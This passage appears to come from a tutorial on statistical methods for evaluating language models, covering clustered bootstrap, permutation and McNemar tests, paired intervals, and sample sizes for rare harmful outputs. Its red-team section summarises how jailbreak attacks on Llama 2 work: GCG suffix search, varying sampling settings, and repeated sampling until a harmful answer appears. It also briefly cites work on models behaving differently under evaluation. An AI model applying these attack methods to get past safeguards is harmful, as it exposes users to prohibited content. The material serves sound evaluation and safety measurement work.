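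A t interval computed from the template averages corrects for the small number of groups, if those averages are roughly normal. With five templates, its multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval for the attack success rate in the red-team example is 50% plus or minus about 21 points. This width reflects how little information five templates provide about how a sixth would perform.

Some researchers use a *nested bootstrap*, which resamples groups and then resamples items within each selected group. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) did this for conversations between pairs of models, with five distinct pairings in one analysis. The intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling conversations. The wider intervals are an improvement, but five pairings are still too few for reliable coverage.

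Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, had even fewer groups. They studied why small language models, when a sentence calls for one of two people's names, briefly prefer the wrong one during training. To test a possible cause, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measured how the preference changed. The prompts came from three sentence templates for three of the models and four templates for the fourth.

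Two measures on four models gave eight effects. All eight intervals were above zero when the bootstrap resampled only items. Resampling templates and then items made the intervals 1.4 to 3.5 times as wide, and two of them included zero. Dahiya and Blondin report both sets because the nested intervals are based on so few groups.

Publishing both sets of intervals shows readers how much the intervals depend on the resampling unit, but the true uncertainty may be larger than either set suggests. As a rough check, replacing the 1.96 multiplier in the nested intervals with the t value for three or four groups would leave only two of the eight intervals excluding zero. However, all eight estimates are positive, so together they support a positive effect more strongly than any single interval does.

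Twenty groups can also be too few when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 answers each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard large-sample test gave p = 0.025, but a studentized cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. Harmful compliance barely varied in some resamples, which made their standard errors unstable.

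The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result and reports that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples. That percentage isn't a p-value, because the resamples centre on the observed effect. The instability is a good reason to distrust the 0.18, but it doesn't make a large-sample test reliable with 20 items, so the result is better treated as unresolved.

### Item noise, answer noise and pairing

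Miller's split between variance from the questions and variance from the model's answers also applies to comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise and measures both across many pairs of models. For one answer from each model to a random item,

variance of A − B = variance of (a − b) + answer variance of A + answer variance of B,

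where a and b are the two models' true pass rates on that item. Pairing can reduce only the first term, because each model's randomness is independent of the other's.

Suppose two models in the red-team example face the same prompts, and the effects of templates and variants correlate at 0.8 between the models. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 11.2 points to 5.7. Part of the remaining error comes from templates that work better against one model than the other. A paired bootstrap over rows would estimate the standard error at only 3.4 points, so it would give false positives about 25% of the time when the models are equal.

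A bootstrap can preserve both pairing and clusters. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) draws one set of prompts for each resample, scores every model on it and ranks the models again. Some models in that study completed only some of the prompts, so its paired tests use only prompts that both models completed.

Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. Averaging several answers per item can therefore reduce the total noise a great deal. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

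Separating the two kinds of noise requires a correction because averaging K answers per question still leaves 1/K of the answer variance in the variance between those averages. Without the correction, Wang's estimate of the item variance on MATH500 was typically off by 70% with five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, since each one contributes the same bias.

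These results come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and Wang doesn't account for clusters of related questions. The balance between answer noise and item noise also depends on how randomly the model answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a high randomness setting and item noise was larger at a low one. In the red-team example, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error for a single model only from 7.9 to 7.6 points, because nearly all of it comes from the templates.

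### Two sources of variation at once

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they tested computer models of the brain. They show several people a set of images and compare how well each model predicts the pattern of brain responses. If the test treats only the people as a sample, the result applies only to those images.

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 experimental conditions, such as images, and then drew a smaller set of conditions for each experiment. Tests that did not account for this sampling gave more false positives as the number of people grew, reaching 60% with 40 people. One model usually has a small accidental advantage on the chosen conditions, and more people make that advantage easier to detect. A rate of 60% means the true standard error was about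 3.7 times the estimated one. The bootstraps that resampled conditions all kept the false positive rate below 5%.

Resampling both people and conditions creates the opposite error. Measurement noise already affects the variation between people and the variation between conditions, so a simple two-way bootstrap counts it three times. Schütt and colleagues combine three bootstrap variances to remove the excess:

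corrected variance = 2 × (people only + conditions only) − both.

If people, conditions and noise each contribute 1 unit of variance, the true total is 3. The one-way bootstraps give 2 each and the two-way bootstrap gives 5, so the correction gives 2 × (2 + 2) − 5 = 3. An evaluation has this structure when several graders score the same answers, or when several training runs of a model are tested on the same prompts. In the simulations, the corrected method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 conditions.

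A nested bootstrap has a milder version of the problem. Template averages already contain the noise from their prompts, and resampling prompts within templates adds it again. In the red-team example, this extra noise happens to offset the 4/5 factor almost exactly, so the typical standard error is 7.9 points, which is correct. With other numbers, the standard error could be too high or too low.

### Paraphrases that every respondent sees

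*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies surveys in which language models play customers. Each simulated customer reads several paraphrases of two messages and says whether the product appeals. A sign test over customers treats them as independent, but they all read the same paraphrases, so a wording that happens to be attractive can shift most of them in the same direction.

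To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe took 50 paraphrases of one message about buying sneakers and split them into two sets, so any reported preference was false. They tested ten models, with 200 random subsamples for each setting. One model always answered yes and so never produced a difference. For the other nine, with 50 customers, the results at the 5% level were:

| Test | Independent unit | False positive rate |
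|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Customer | 31% to 72% |
| Permutation test | Paraphrase | 2% to 8% |

The permutation test averages the customers' answers to each paraphrase. Then, for each pair of paraphrases, it randomly flips the sign of the difference between the messages. With only ten customers, the sign test's false positive rate was 0% to 32%. As in the brain simulations, sampling more of the wrong unit made the test worse.

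The sign test's rates are higher than one would expect if two models answered the same prompts, because the two messages in the survey had different paraphrases, so the effects of wording didn't cancel.

Too few paraphrases are also a problem for the permutation test. Five paraphrases, like five discordant items, allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and a test that tried every pattern could never reject at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report detecting real differences up to 67% of the time with five paraphrases. Their procedure, as described, could do that only through noise from a small number of random sign flips, so those power figures are doubtful.

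They advise using a fixed number of runs for more paraphrases instead of more repeats. For one model, a test with 50 customers detected a difference 90% of the time with 20 paraphrases and five repeats, compared with 29% with five paraphrases and 20 repeats. The size of that gain is uncertain because the five-paraphrase figures are in doubt, but the variance formula supports the advice when wording matters. In the red-team example, 20 templates with 15 variants each and one run per variant would also produce 300 rows, and would reduce the standard error for new templates from 7.9 points to 4.5.

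## Permutation and exact tests: what they guarantee and what they cost

In the simulations described so far, permutation tests kept their false positive rates close to the nominal level where the bootstrap often did not. A short proof extends this control of false positives beyond the simulated cases to every statistic and suite size, but its assumptions can fail. Permutation tests also often miss real differences on small pass/fail suites.

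### Why the false positive rate holds

Suppose two models answer the same n prompts. If they don't differ, each prompt's pair of results was as likely to come out with the labels the other way round. This is exchangeability, and the rest follows from it:

1. Fix a statistic T in advance, such as the gap in pass rates.
2. List all M = 2ⁿ ways of keeping or swapping the labels on each item, and compute T for each. The observed labelling is on the list.
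3. Under exchangeability, every labelling on the list was equally likely to be the observed one.
4. Give each labelling a p-value, the share of the list with T at least as large as its own. The labellings with p-values of α or less all have T among the αM largest values, so there are at most αM of them.
5. The chance that the observed labelling is one of these is therefore at most α.

With ten items there are 1,024 labellings, and at most 51 of them can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the false positive rate can't exceed 51/1,024, or 4.98%.

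The argument does not depend on what T measures. If T is a distance that comes out too high in small samples, it does so for every labelling, so the bias does not invalidate the ranking. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for any function chosen before seeing the data. A researcher who chooses T afterwards has to repeat the selection procedure in every shuffle.

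Most suites have too many labellings to list, so software draws a random selection. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the resulting test can be exact, though they note that people tend to regard it as an approximation. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives an intuitive reason. If the observed labelling and the random ones are exchangeable, so are their values of T, and the ranking argument applies to that shorter list, which must include the observed labelling.

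Because of ties, the proof shows only that the false positive rate is at most α. *Permutation tests of non-exchangeable null models* (2018) restates a 1943 result of Scheffé's, which implies that the rate is exactly α if the test rejects for exactly a share α of the labellings. Pass/fail results seldom allow this, since many labellings give the same gap.

### What exchangeability requires

A permutation test can detect any difference associated with the model labels, including a difference in test conditions. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robots that move objects between bins, reports that one model completed 57.8% of its work when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side, and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. If one model had run mostly in the easier layout, the test would have found a difference caused by the layout rather than the models. PhAIL guards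 against this by choosing at random which model runs next. When comparing two language models, the equivalent is to use the same prompts, settings and grader for both.

The labels must also be exchangeable within the unit the claim is about, so a test of a claim about new attack templates must swap all of a template's labels together.

Equal true averages aren't enough to guarantee a permutation test's false positive rate. Suppose model A scores 1 point higher than model B on 90% of prompts and 9 points lower on the other 10%, so that their true averages are equal. A suite of ten prompts has a 35% chance of including none on which A scores lower. All ten differences then favour A, and the permutation test gives p = 2/1,024, or 0.002. As a test of equal averages, it therefore has a false positive rate of 35%. The models do differ, but a reader would take the result to mean that A scores higher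 on average. For paired results, this error fades as the suite grows.

When two separate samples differ in size, the false positive rate can stay wrong however large they grow. Suppose a researcher compares the average severity of 20 failures from one model with that of 200 from another. The true averages are equal, but the smaller sample's scores have four times the variance. Shuffling mixes the two groups and so underestimates how much the smaller one's average varies. Under a normal approximation, the false positive rate is 25% instead of the intended 5%, and it stays there if both samples grow in proportion. If the larger sample has four times the variance instead, the rate is about 0.1%. Dividing the difference by a standard error that uses each group's own variance, recalculated for every shuffle, brings the rate close to 5% in large samples.

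This problem does not arise with paired pass/fail results when each model gives one answer per item and the items are independent. If models A and B have the same true pass rate, an item is as likely to be passed only by A as only by B, so swapping the labels does not change the distribution of results. Equal pass rates and exchangeable labels are therefore the same hypothesis.

Shuffling also doesn't directly give an interval for the size of a difference, because the shuffled differences centre on zero whatever the true difference is. For continuous scores, the researcher can build an interval by subtracting a trial value from all of A's scores, rerunning the test, and keeping every trial value that the test doesn't reject. This assumes A's advantage is the same on every item, which makes no sense for pass/fail scores, so those suites need a separate interval method.

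### The price in discordant items

On a pass/fail suite, swapping the two models' labels on an item changes the gap between their scores only if the models disagree on that item. If they disagree on k items, there are 2ᵏ ways to assign the labels on those items, and the two most extreme are those in which one model wins all k. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ᵏ.

| Discordant items | Smallest possible p-value | Closest split that is significant at 5% | Actual false positive rate |
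|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 0.063 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6–0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 8–0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9–1 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 10–2 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 15–5 | 4.1% |

With fewer than six discordant items, no result can be significant at the 5% level, however many prompts the suite has. With six or more, the actual false positive rate varies but stays below 5%, because the split can change only by whole items. Tests on separate samples also have a smallest possible p-value. Three training runs of one method and three of another allow only 20 groupings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.1. Four runs of each allow 70 groupings, which lowers it to 0.029.

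Suppose a suite has 40 prompts and, in the population, A alone passes 20% of prompts and B alone passes 5%. A's true lead is then 15 points, which most teams would consider large. The suite has ten discordant items on average. The permutation test's power, calculated exactly, is 36%, so it misses the difference nearly two times in three. When it finds A better, A's observed lead is at least 15 points, because no smaller lead can be significant.

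Arkhangelskiy gives a standard formula for the number of items needed to reach 80% power at the 5% level. If the models disagree on a share q of items and the true difference is Δ, then

N ≈ (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − Δ²))²/Δ².

For the example, N is about 85, and the exact test needs somewhat more. For a difference of 5 points, the formula gives about 310 items if the models disagree on 10% of them and 780 if they disagree on 25%. (The paper states 600 and 1,500, roughly twice what its formula yields.)

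### McNemar's tests and two intervals on one dataset

Suppose the two models get these results on 40 prompts:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 17 | 9 |
| A fails | 2 | 12 |

A passes 26 of 40 (65%) and B passes 19 (47.5%), so A leads by 17.5 points. Let b be the number of items that only A passes, c the number that only B passes, k their sum and m the smaller of the two. *McNemar's exact test* is the permutation test written as a formula:

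exact p = 2 × [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m)]/2ᵏ,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k, and any result above 1 counts as 1. Here k = 11 and m = 2, so p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.065.

The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split, to offset the exact test's caution:

mid-p = exact p − C(k, m)/2ᵏ.

This gives 0.065 − 0.027 = 0.039. The mid-p test does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. With eight discordant items, it counts a 7–1 split as significant, and two equal models produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 7.0% of the time. Averaged over suites, the false positive rate is usually still below 5%. For 40 prompts with a quarter of the population discordant, it is 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the exact test, and the power to detect the 15-point lead rises from 36% to 47%.

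For a single pass rate, the *Wilson interval* keeps every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂. It computes the standard error from the candidate, as √(p(1 − p)/n), and not from p̂. Solving for the endpoints, with z = 1.96, gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval is 49.5% to 77.9% for model A and 32.9% to 62.5% for model B. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the models differ, because each interval ignores the pairing. The Wilson interval also never has zero width. For 20 passes out of 20, the bootstrap gives 100% to 100%, while Wilson gives 83.9% to 100%. For 7 out of 10, Wilson gives 40% to 89%.

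The *Bonett–Price interval*, which Bonett and Price published in 2012, covers the paired difference. It adds one invented win for each model and then applies the usual formula. With b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

b′ − c′ ± 1.96√([b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²]/(n + 2)).

For these results, the interval runs from +0.6 to +32.7 points. If two models agree on all 20 items of a suite, it runs from −12.6 to +12.6 points. If one model wins on four of the 20 items and loses on none, it runs from −2 to +39 points and so includes zero, unlike the percentile interval.

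The methods disagree about whether A's 9–2 lead is significant:

| Method | Result for the 40 prompts |
|---|---|
| McNemar's exact test | p = 0.065 |
| McNemar's mid-p test | p = 0.039 |
| McNemar's large-sample formula, (b − c)²/(b + c) | p = 0.035 |
| Bonett–Price interval | +0.6 to +32.7 points |
| Percentile bootstrap interval | +2.5 to +32.5 points |

The exact test is the only one of the five with a guaranteed false positive rate, and the only one whose result is not significant. The evidence is borderline, and a team that chose its test after seeing all five results could report the result as significant or not.

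### Arawjo's comparison of tests

In September 2026, Arawjo compared these tests with the bootstrap on synthetic and real results, again swapping labels at random on the real ones to measure false positives. Averaged over suite sizes, the results for pass/fail items were:

| Test | False positives, synthetic | False positives, real | Worst setting, real | Power, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's exact test | 1.0% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 29.0% |
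| McNemar's mid-p test | 1.9% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 33.5% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 2.0% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 34.1% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 35.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.9% | 4.7% | 12.7% | 36.8% |

The permutation test, the sign test and McNemar's exact test are the same test on pass/fail items, so their figures are identical. The test's true false positive rate can't exceed 5% on these shuffled data, so the 6.3% measured in its worst setting reflects simulation noise from running 300 suites per setting.

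On continuous scores, the permutation test had a false positive rate of 4.8% and power of 54.1%, compared with 6.6% and 58.1% for the percentile bootstrap. A t-test did as well as the permutation test, with a false positive rate of 4.9% and power of 54.2%. The permutation test was weaker on ratings from 1 to 5, where its false positive rate was only 2.7% and its power was 43.2%, compared with the t-test's power of 49.2%. Tied totals are probably the reason, as they are for pass/fail items.

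Arawjo found that only two resampling methods, the permutation test and the smooth bootstrap, kept the false positive rate near or below the nominal level for every type of data and every sample size. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to the resampled values, which offsets the usual narrowness of the bootstrap distribution. But on synthetic pass/fail comparisons, its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 82.4% of the time.

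Arawjo recommends the mid-p test for pass/fail items and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for numeric scores. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks that favour each model. On pass/fail items, the paired t-test can give too many false positives when few items are discordant, even though the table shows that it has more power than mid-p and an average false positive rate below 5%. For example, if one model has four wins and no losses among 20 items, the t-test gives p = 0.04, but when two equal models have four discordant items, one of them wins all four 12.5% of the time.

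In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small model sorted 120 support tickets into categories under eight different prompts. Arawjo treated the scores on all 120 tickets as the truth and drew suites of 20 tickets from them. With 28 pairs of prompts to compare, each interval had to be widened so that all 28 would be correct at once 95% of the time. At least one widened interval was wrong in about 90% of suites with the bootstrap, compared with 0.6% with Bonett–Price.

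The Bonett–Price intervals were so wide, however, that they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of suites. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%. That 97% may be too high, because 80 tickets make up two thirds of the 120. If Arawjo drew them without replacement, the suites varied much less than suites of 80 new tickets would.

### The dispute over Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each true pass rate is before any results are seen, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, s passes and f failures give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the 95% interval. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval is 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval for a single model. Arawjo chose Wilson for consistency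 with the other methods and found that it covered the true rate 95.6% of the time on synthetic suites of 15 items.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues model each item as a pair of correlated normal variables, one per model, and a model passes the item when its variable is above zero. The prior treats all pass rates as equally plausible and gives more weight to positive correlations, since hard questions tend to be hard for both models. The software draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior, weights each by how probable it makes the observed results, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, this method had the right coverage even on small suites.

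That test favored the Bayesian method because the simulated pass rates and correlations came from the same distributions as the prior, and an interval computed from the correct prior has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and report that coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal-curve methods, but those methods are weak baselines on small suites.

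Arawjo compared the method with Bonett–Price on synthetic pass/fail pairs:

| | Bayesian paired interval | Bonett–Price interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Coverage in the worst setting | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Power | 24.4% | 20.4% |
| Time per interval | 5.3 ms | 0.07 ms |

Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price for its worst-case coverage, false positive rate and speed, but the margin is small, and speed hardly matters when running the models takes hours. With 300 suites per setting, Bonett–Price's worst result of 91.7% could easily come from a method whose true coverage is 95% everywhere. The Bayesian interval's worst result of 89.0% probably could not, so that interval seems to fall short somewhere. But it also has more power, and on real data the two methods scored nearly the same on a measure that combines width and coverage.

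According to Arawjo, the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which is a stronger reason for care. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 random draws fit the data well as the data become more informative, so the interval comes to depend on a handful of draws. More draws or a better sampling method should help.

Bonett–Price is simpler than the Bayesian approach for an ordinary difference in pass rates on a small suite, and loses little by comparison. The Bayesian approach is more useful where no standard formula exists, as with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. It can also give the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value can't, but that probability depends on the prior.

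### Comparing a model with itself

An evaluation combines many steps, and the full procedure can be unsound even if every step is sound. A team can test the procedure on data with no true difference, either by splitting one model's results at random and treating the halves as two models, or by shuffling the labels on real results. The team then runs the full analysis hundreds of times this way and counts how often the analysis finds a difference.

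In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured the false positive rate of a method that compares every pair of models on a benchmark at once. They tested up to 15 open models on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks with 2,365 questions each. They shuffled the model labels within each question 200 times per benchmark. The family-wise error rate, the share of shuffles with at least one false positive, was 5.0%, 6.0%, 6.5% and 7.0% on the four benchmarks. The total was 49 of 800 shuffles, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%. But 200 shuffles give only a rough estimate for each benchmark, and the 95% Wilson interval for the highest rate runs from 4% to 11%. The method also relies on large samples, so these results don't show how it would behave on forty questions.

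In a study published in May 2026, Arkhangelskiy checked a test that uses a less familiar statistic, the largest gap between two robots' distributions of completion times for each type of object, averaged over four objects. The test pools both robots' episodes and draws new groups with replacement. Arkhangelskiy ran it on random halves of each model's episodes, on halves of the human operators' episodes, and on pairs of models with labels shuffled within the same object and bin position. Over seven set-ups with 500 trials each, the false positive rate ranged from 4.2% to 7.8% and averaged 6.0%.

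An average of 6.0% over 3,500 trials is more than chance would explain. Drawing with replacement is a likelier cause than using only 500 resamples, because a pooled bootstrap makes the null distances slightly too small. Arkhangelskiy suggests that using 500 resamples made the p-values too coarse, but that could add no more than about 0.2 points. Shuffling the labels inside the test would have kept the rate at or below 5% in all seven set-ups. The excess is too small to affect PhAIL's clearest results, which have p-values of about 0.001 or less after correction.

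These checks miss some causes of false positives. Li and Ni show one with a second test, in which they compared each model's scores on half of 16 prompt versions with its own scores on the other half. The versions combined four wordings with four orders of the answer options, and each model had answered every question under all of them. An analysis that averaged over two settings, one with solved examples in the prompt and one without, declared a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons. Shuffling labels within a question cannot reveal this problem, because both models' results come from the same 16 versions. Adding questions doesn't help either, because it only makes the effect of the wording easier to detect.

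Li and Ni's own method produced a false winner in 3.6% of the same comparisons. It names a winner only if the same model leads significantly in both settings, so a false winner requires two errors in the same direction. This stricter rule can miss real differences when the settings agree. In simulations with stable rankings, the method gave the correct verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged analysis found a difference for nearly all of them.

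Shuffling can also hide clustering. If one model does better on some attack templates and the other on the rest, swapping labels item by item breaks up each model's clusters of wins and makes the items look independent. A test that wrongly treats items as independent will then pass the check. Helm and Priebe found up to 72% false positives for the sign test over simulated customers when they split the paraphrases. They would have found 5% or less if they had shuffled each customer's answers separately. The check has to shuffle or split the units that would be newly sampled for a new suite.

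Running one model twice on the same prompts also leaves out the variation that arises when two models have equal averages but do well on different prompts. Two runs of one model have the same true pass rate on every prompt, so they differ only through the randomness of the answers. Checks of this kind don't measure power either, because a procedure that never reports a difference would pass them all. A team should therefore also add a known difference to the data and see how often the procedure detects it.

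Some choices, such as which variables to drop after a first look at the data, are hard to write into a resampling script, but an AI agent doing the analysis can repeat them. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave a coding agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and had it rate its answer from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times unchanged and 100 times with every column shuffled. On a dataset about California schools, its answers averaged 55.8, significantly above the midpoint, but they overlapped too much with its answers to the shuffled data to count as evidence. The significance test resampled the agent's runs, not the schools, so it could show only that the agent leaned consistently towards yes.

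## Red-team suites: rare failures and grading errors

Red-teamers write prompts that try to get prohibited answers from a model, and they usually report the attack success rate. Most attempts fail against a well-protected model, so a suite may produce only one or two harmful answers, or none, which leaves very little to resample. An automated grader usually determines which answers count as harmful, and when harmful answers are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them.

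### How many clean prompts exclude a 1% rate

If a model's true harm rate is p, it gets through n independent prompts without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, this probability must be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.07.

A suite needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure when the true failure rate is 1%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, any small failure rate p requires about 3/p prompts, and a run of n prompts with no failures excludes rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Forty prompts with no failures exclude only rates above 7.2%. The bootstrap is no use here because its interval has zero width when a suite has no failures.

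The 299 figure is for an upper limit alone. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so it requires 368 prompts. A team that wants to allow for one harmful answer must decide so beforehand and use 473 prompts. If it instead plans 299 prompts and adds 174 more after seeing one harmful answer, the model gets two chances to pass, and a model with a 1% harm rate would pass 7.6% of the time.

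A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared the wording of two red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

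### What a clean result says about a halved rate

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, calculated how far a clean result supports the claim that a harm rate has halved. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% produces no harmful answers 59.4% of the time. A model with half that rate does so 77.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

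0.594/0.771 = 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% probability after a clean result.

The same suite says much more about common harms. For rates of 1% and 0.5% the ratio is 0.07, which would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur's sample sizes for clean results are:

| Purpose | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
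|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold towards half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold towards half the rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4 for a rate of 1% and 520 prompts. However, both results favour the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. At a 1% rate we would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one gives a likelihood ratio of 0.15.

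Comparing two models takes more prompts than showing that one model rarely fails. Kaur estimates that a one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, and that 520 prompts give a 22.6% chance. If the models' failures are independent, 520 prompts yield about eight discordant items, and a two-sided exact sign test detects the difference roughly 7% of the time.

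All these figures assume independent trials, and prompts that share a template provide less information than their number suggests. Kaur's employer matters little to the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat, but it could matter more to the paper's case for skilled attackers, since security companies sell such testing. The argument is that if a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. But if the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, one failed campaign gives a ratio of only 0.67. These rates are invented, and estimating real ones requires trying the team on a model known to have the flaw. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers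 to earlier ones.

Another way to study rare harms is to sample each prompt more cleverly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produces a harmful answer to many more prompts than a single sample does. It estimates the small probability of a harmful answer by steering the model towards harm and using rare-event statistics. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and allocates more samples to partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful. Both methods can make the estimate for a given prompt more precise, but neither makes up for having too few kinds of prompt.

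### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate can be measured per prompt or per answer, and the two rates may differ a lot. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, so if one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per answer could be anything from 0.2% to 1.2%.

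Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when a comparison between two such rates is meaningful. The authors, all at Microsoft, treat each rate as an estimate of a probability that the researcher has to define. Two rates are comparable if they share:

- the threat, including what the attacker knows and can do;
- the population of harmful requests from which the prompts come;
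- the number of attempts per request, and the rule for combining them;
- the criterion for success, which the grader must also apply equally well to both models.

Their main example violates the third condition. An earlier study compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling answers, succeeded on 89%. But the first attack had one answer per request, whereas the second drew 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one that looked most harmful.

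If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same model and the same prompts can then give very different rates:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If one team tests model A with a single attempt per prompt and another tests an identical model B with the best of 50 attempts, B will look far less safe. Resampling the prompts won't reveal the problem, because the gap appears in almost every resample. A significance test would correctly find that the two quantities differ, but the difference comes from the number of attempts.

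Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by sending 160 unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% for one attempt per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts each. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but a new attack should clearly have to beat plain repetition.

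The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. If 5% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the best of ten attempts still gives 5%, not the 40% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. In another experiment by the same group, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with randomness because the successes were spread over more prompts. Researchers therefore need the results of every attempt.

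The prompts can also invalidate the comparison. One published suite had ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found one prompt whose answer would clearly violate it, seven borderline prompts and two harmless ones. A high success rate on such prompts is little evidence about safety.

### A grader that errs more on one model

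Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is on average

sθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 5%. The grader catches every failure, but it wrongly flags 10% of model A's safe answers and 2% of model B's, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length. The reported rates are

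- model A: 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.5%;
- model B: 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.9%.

A looks more than twice as dangerous. Out of 1,000 answers from A, the grader flags 145, and only 50 of those are harmful.

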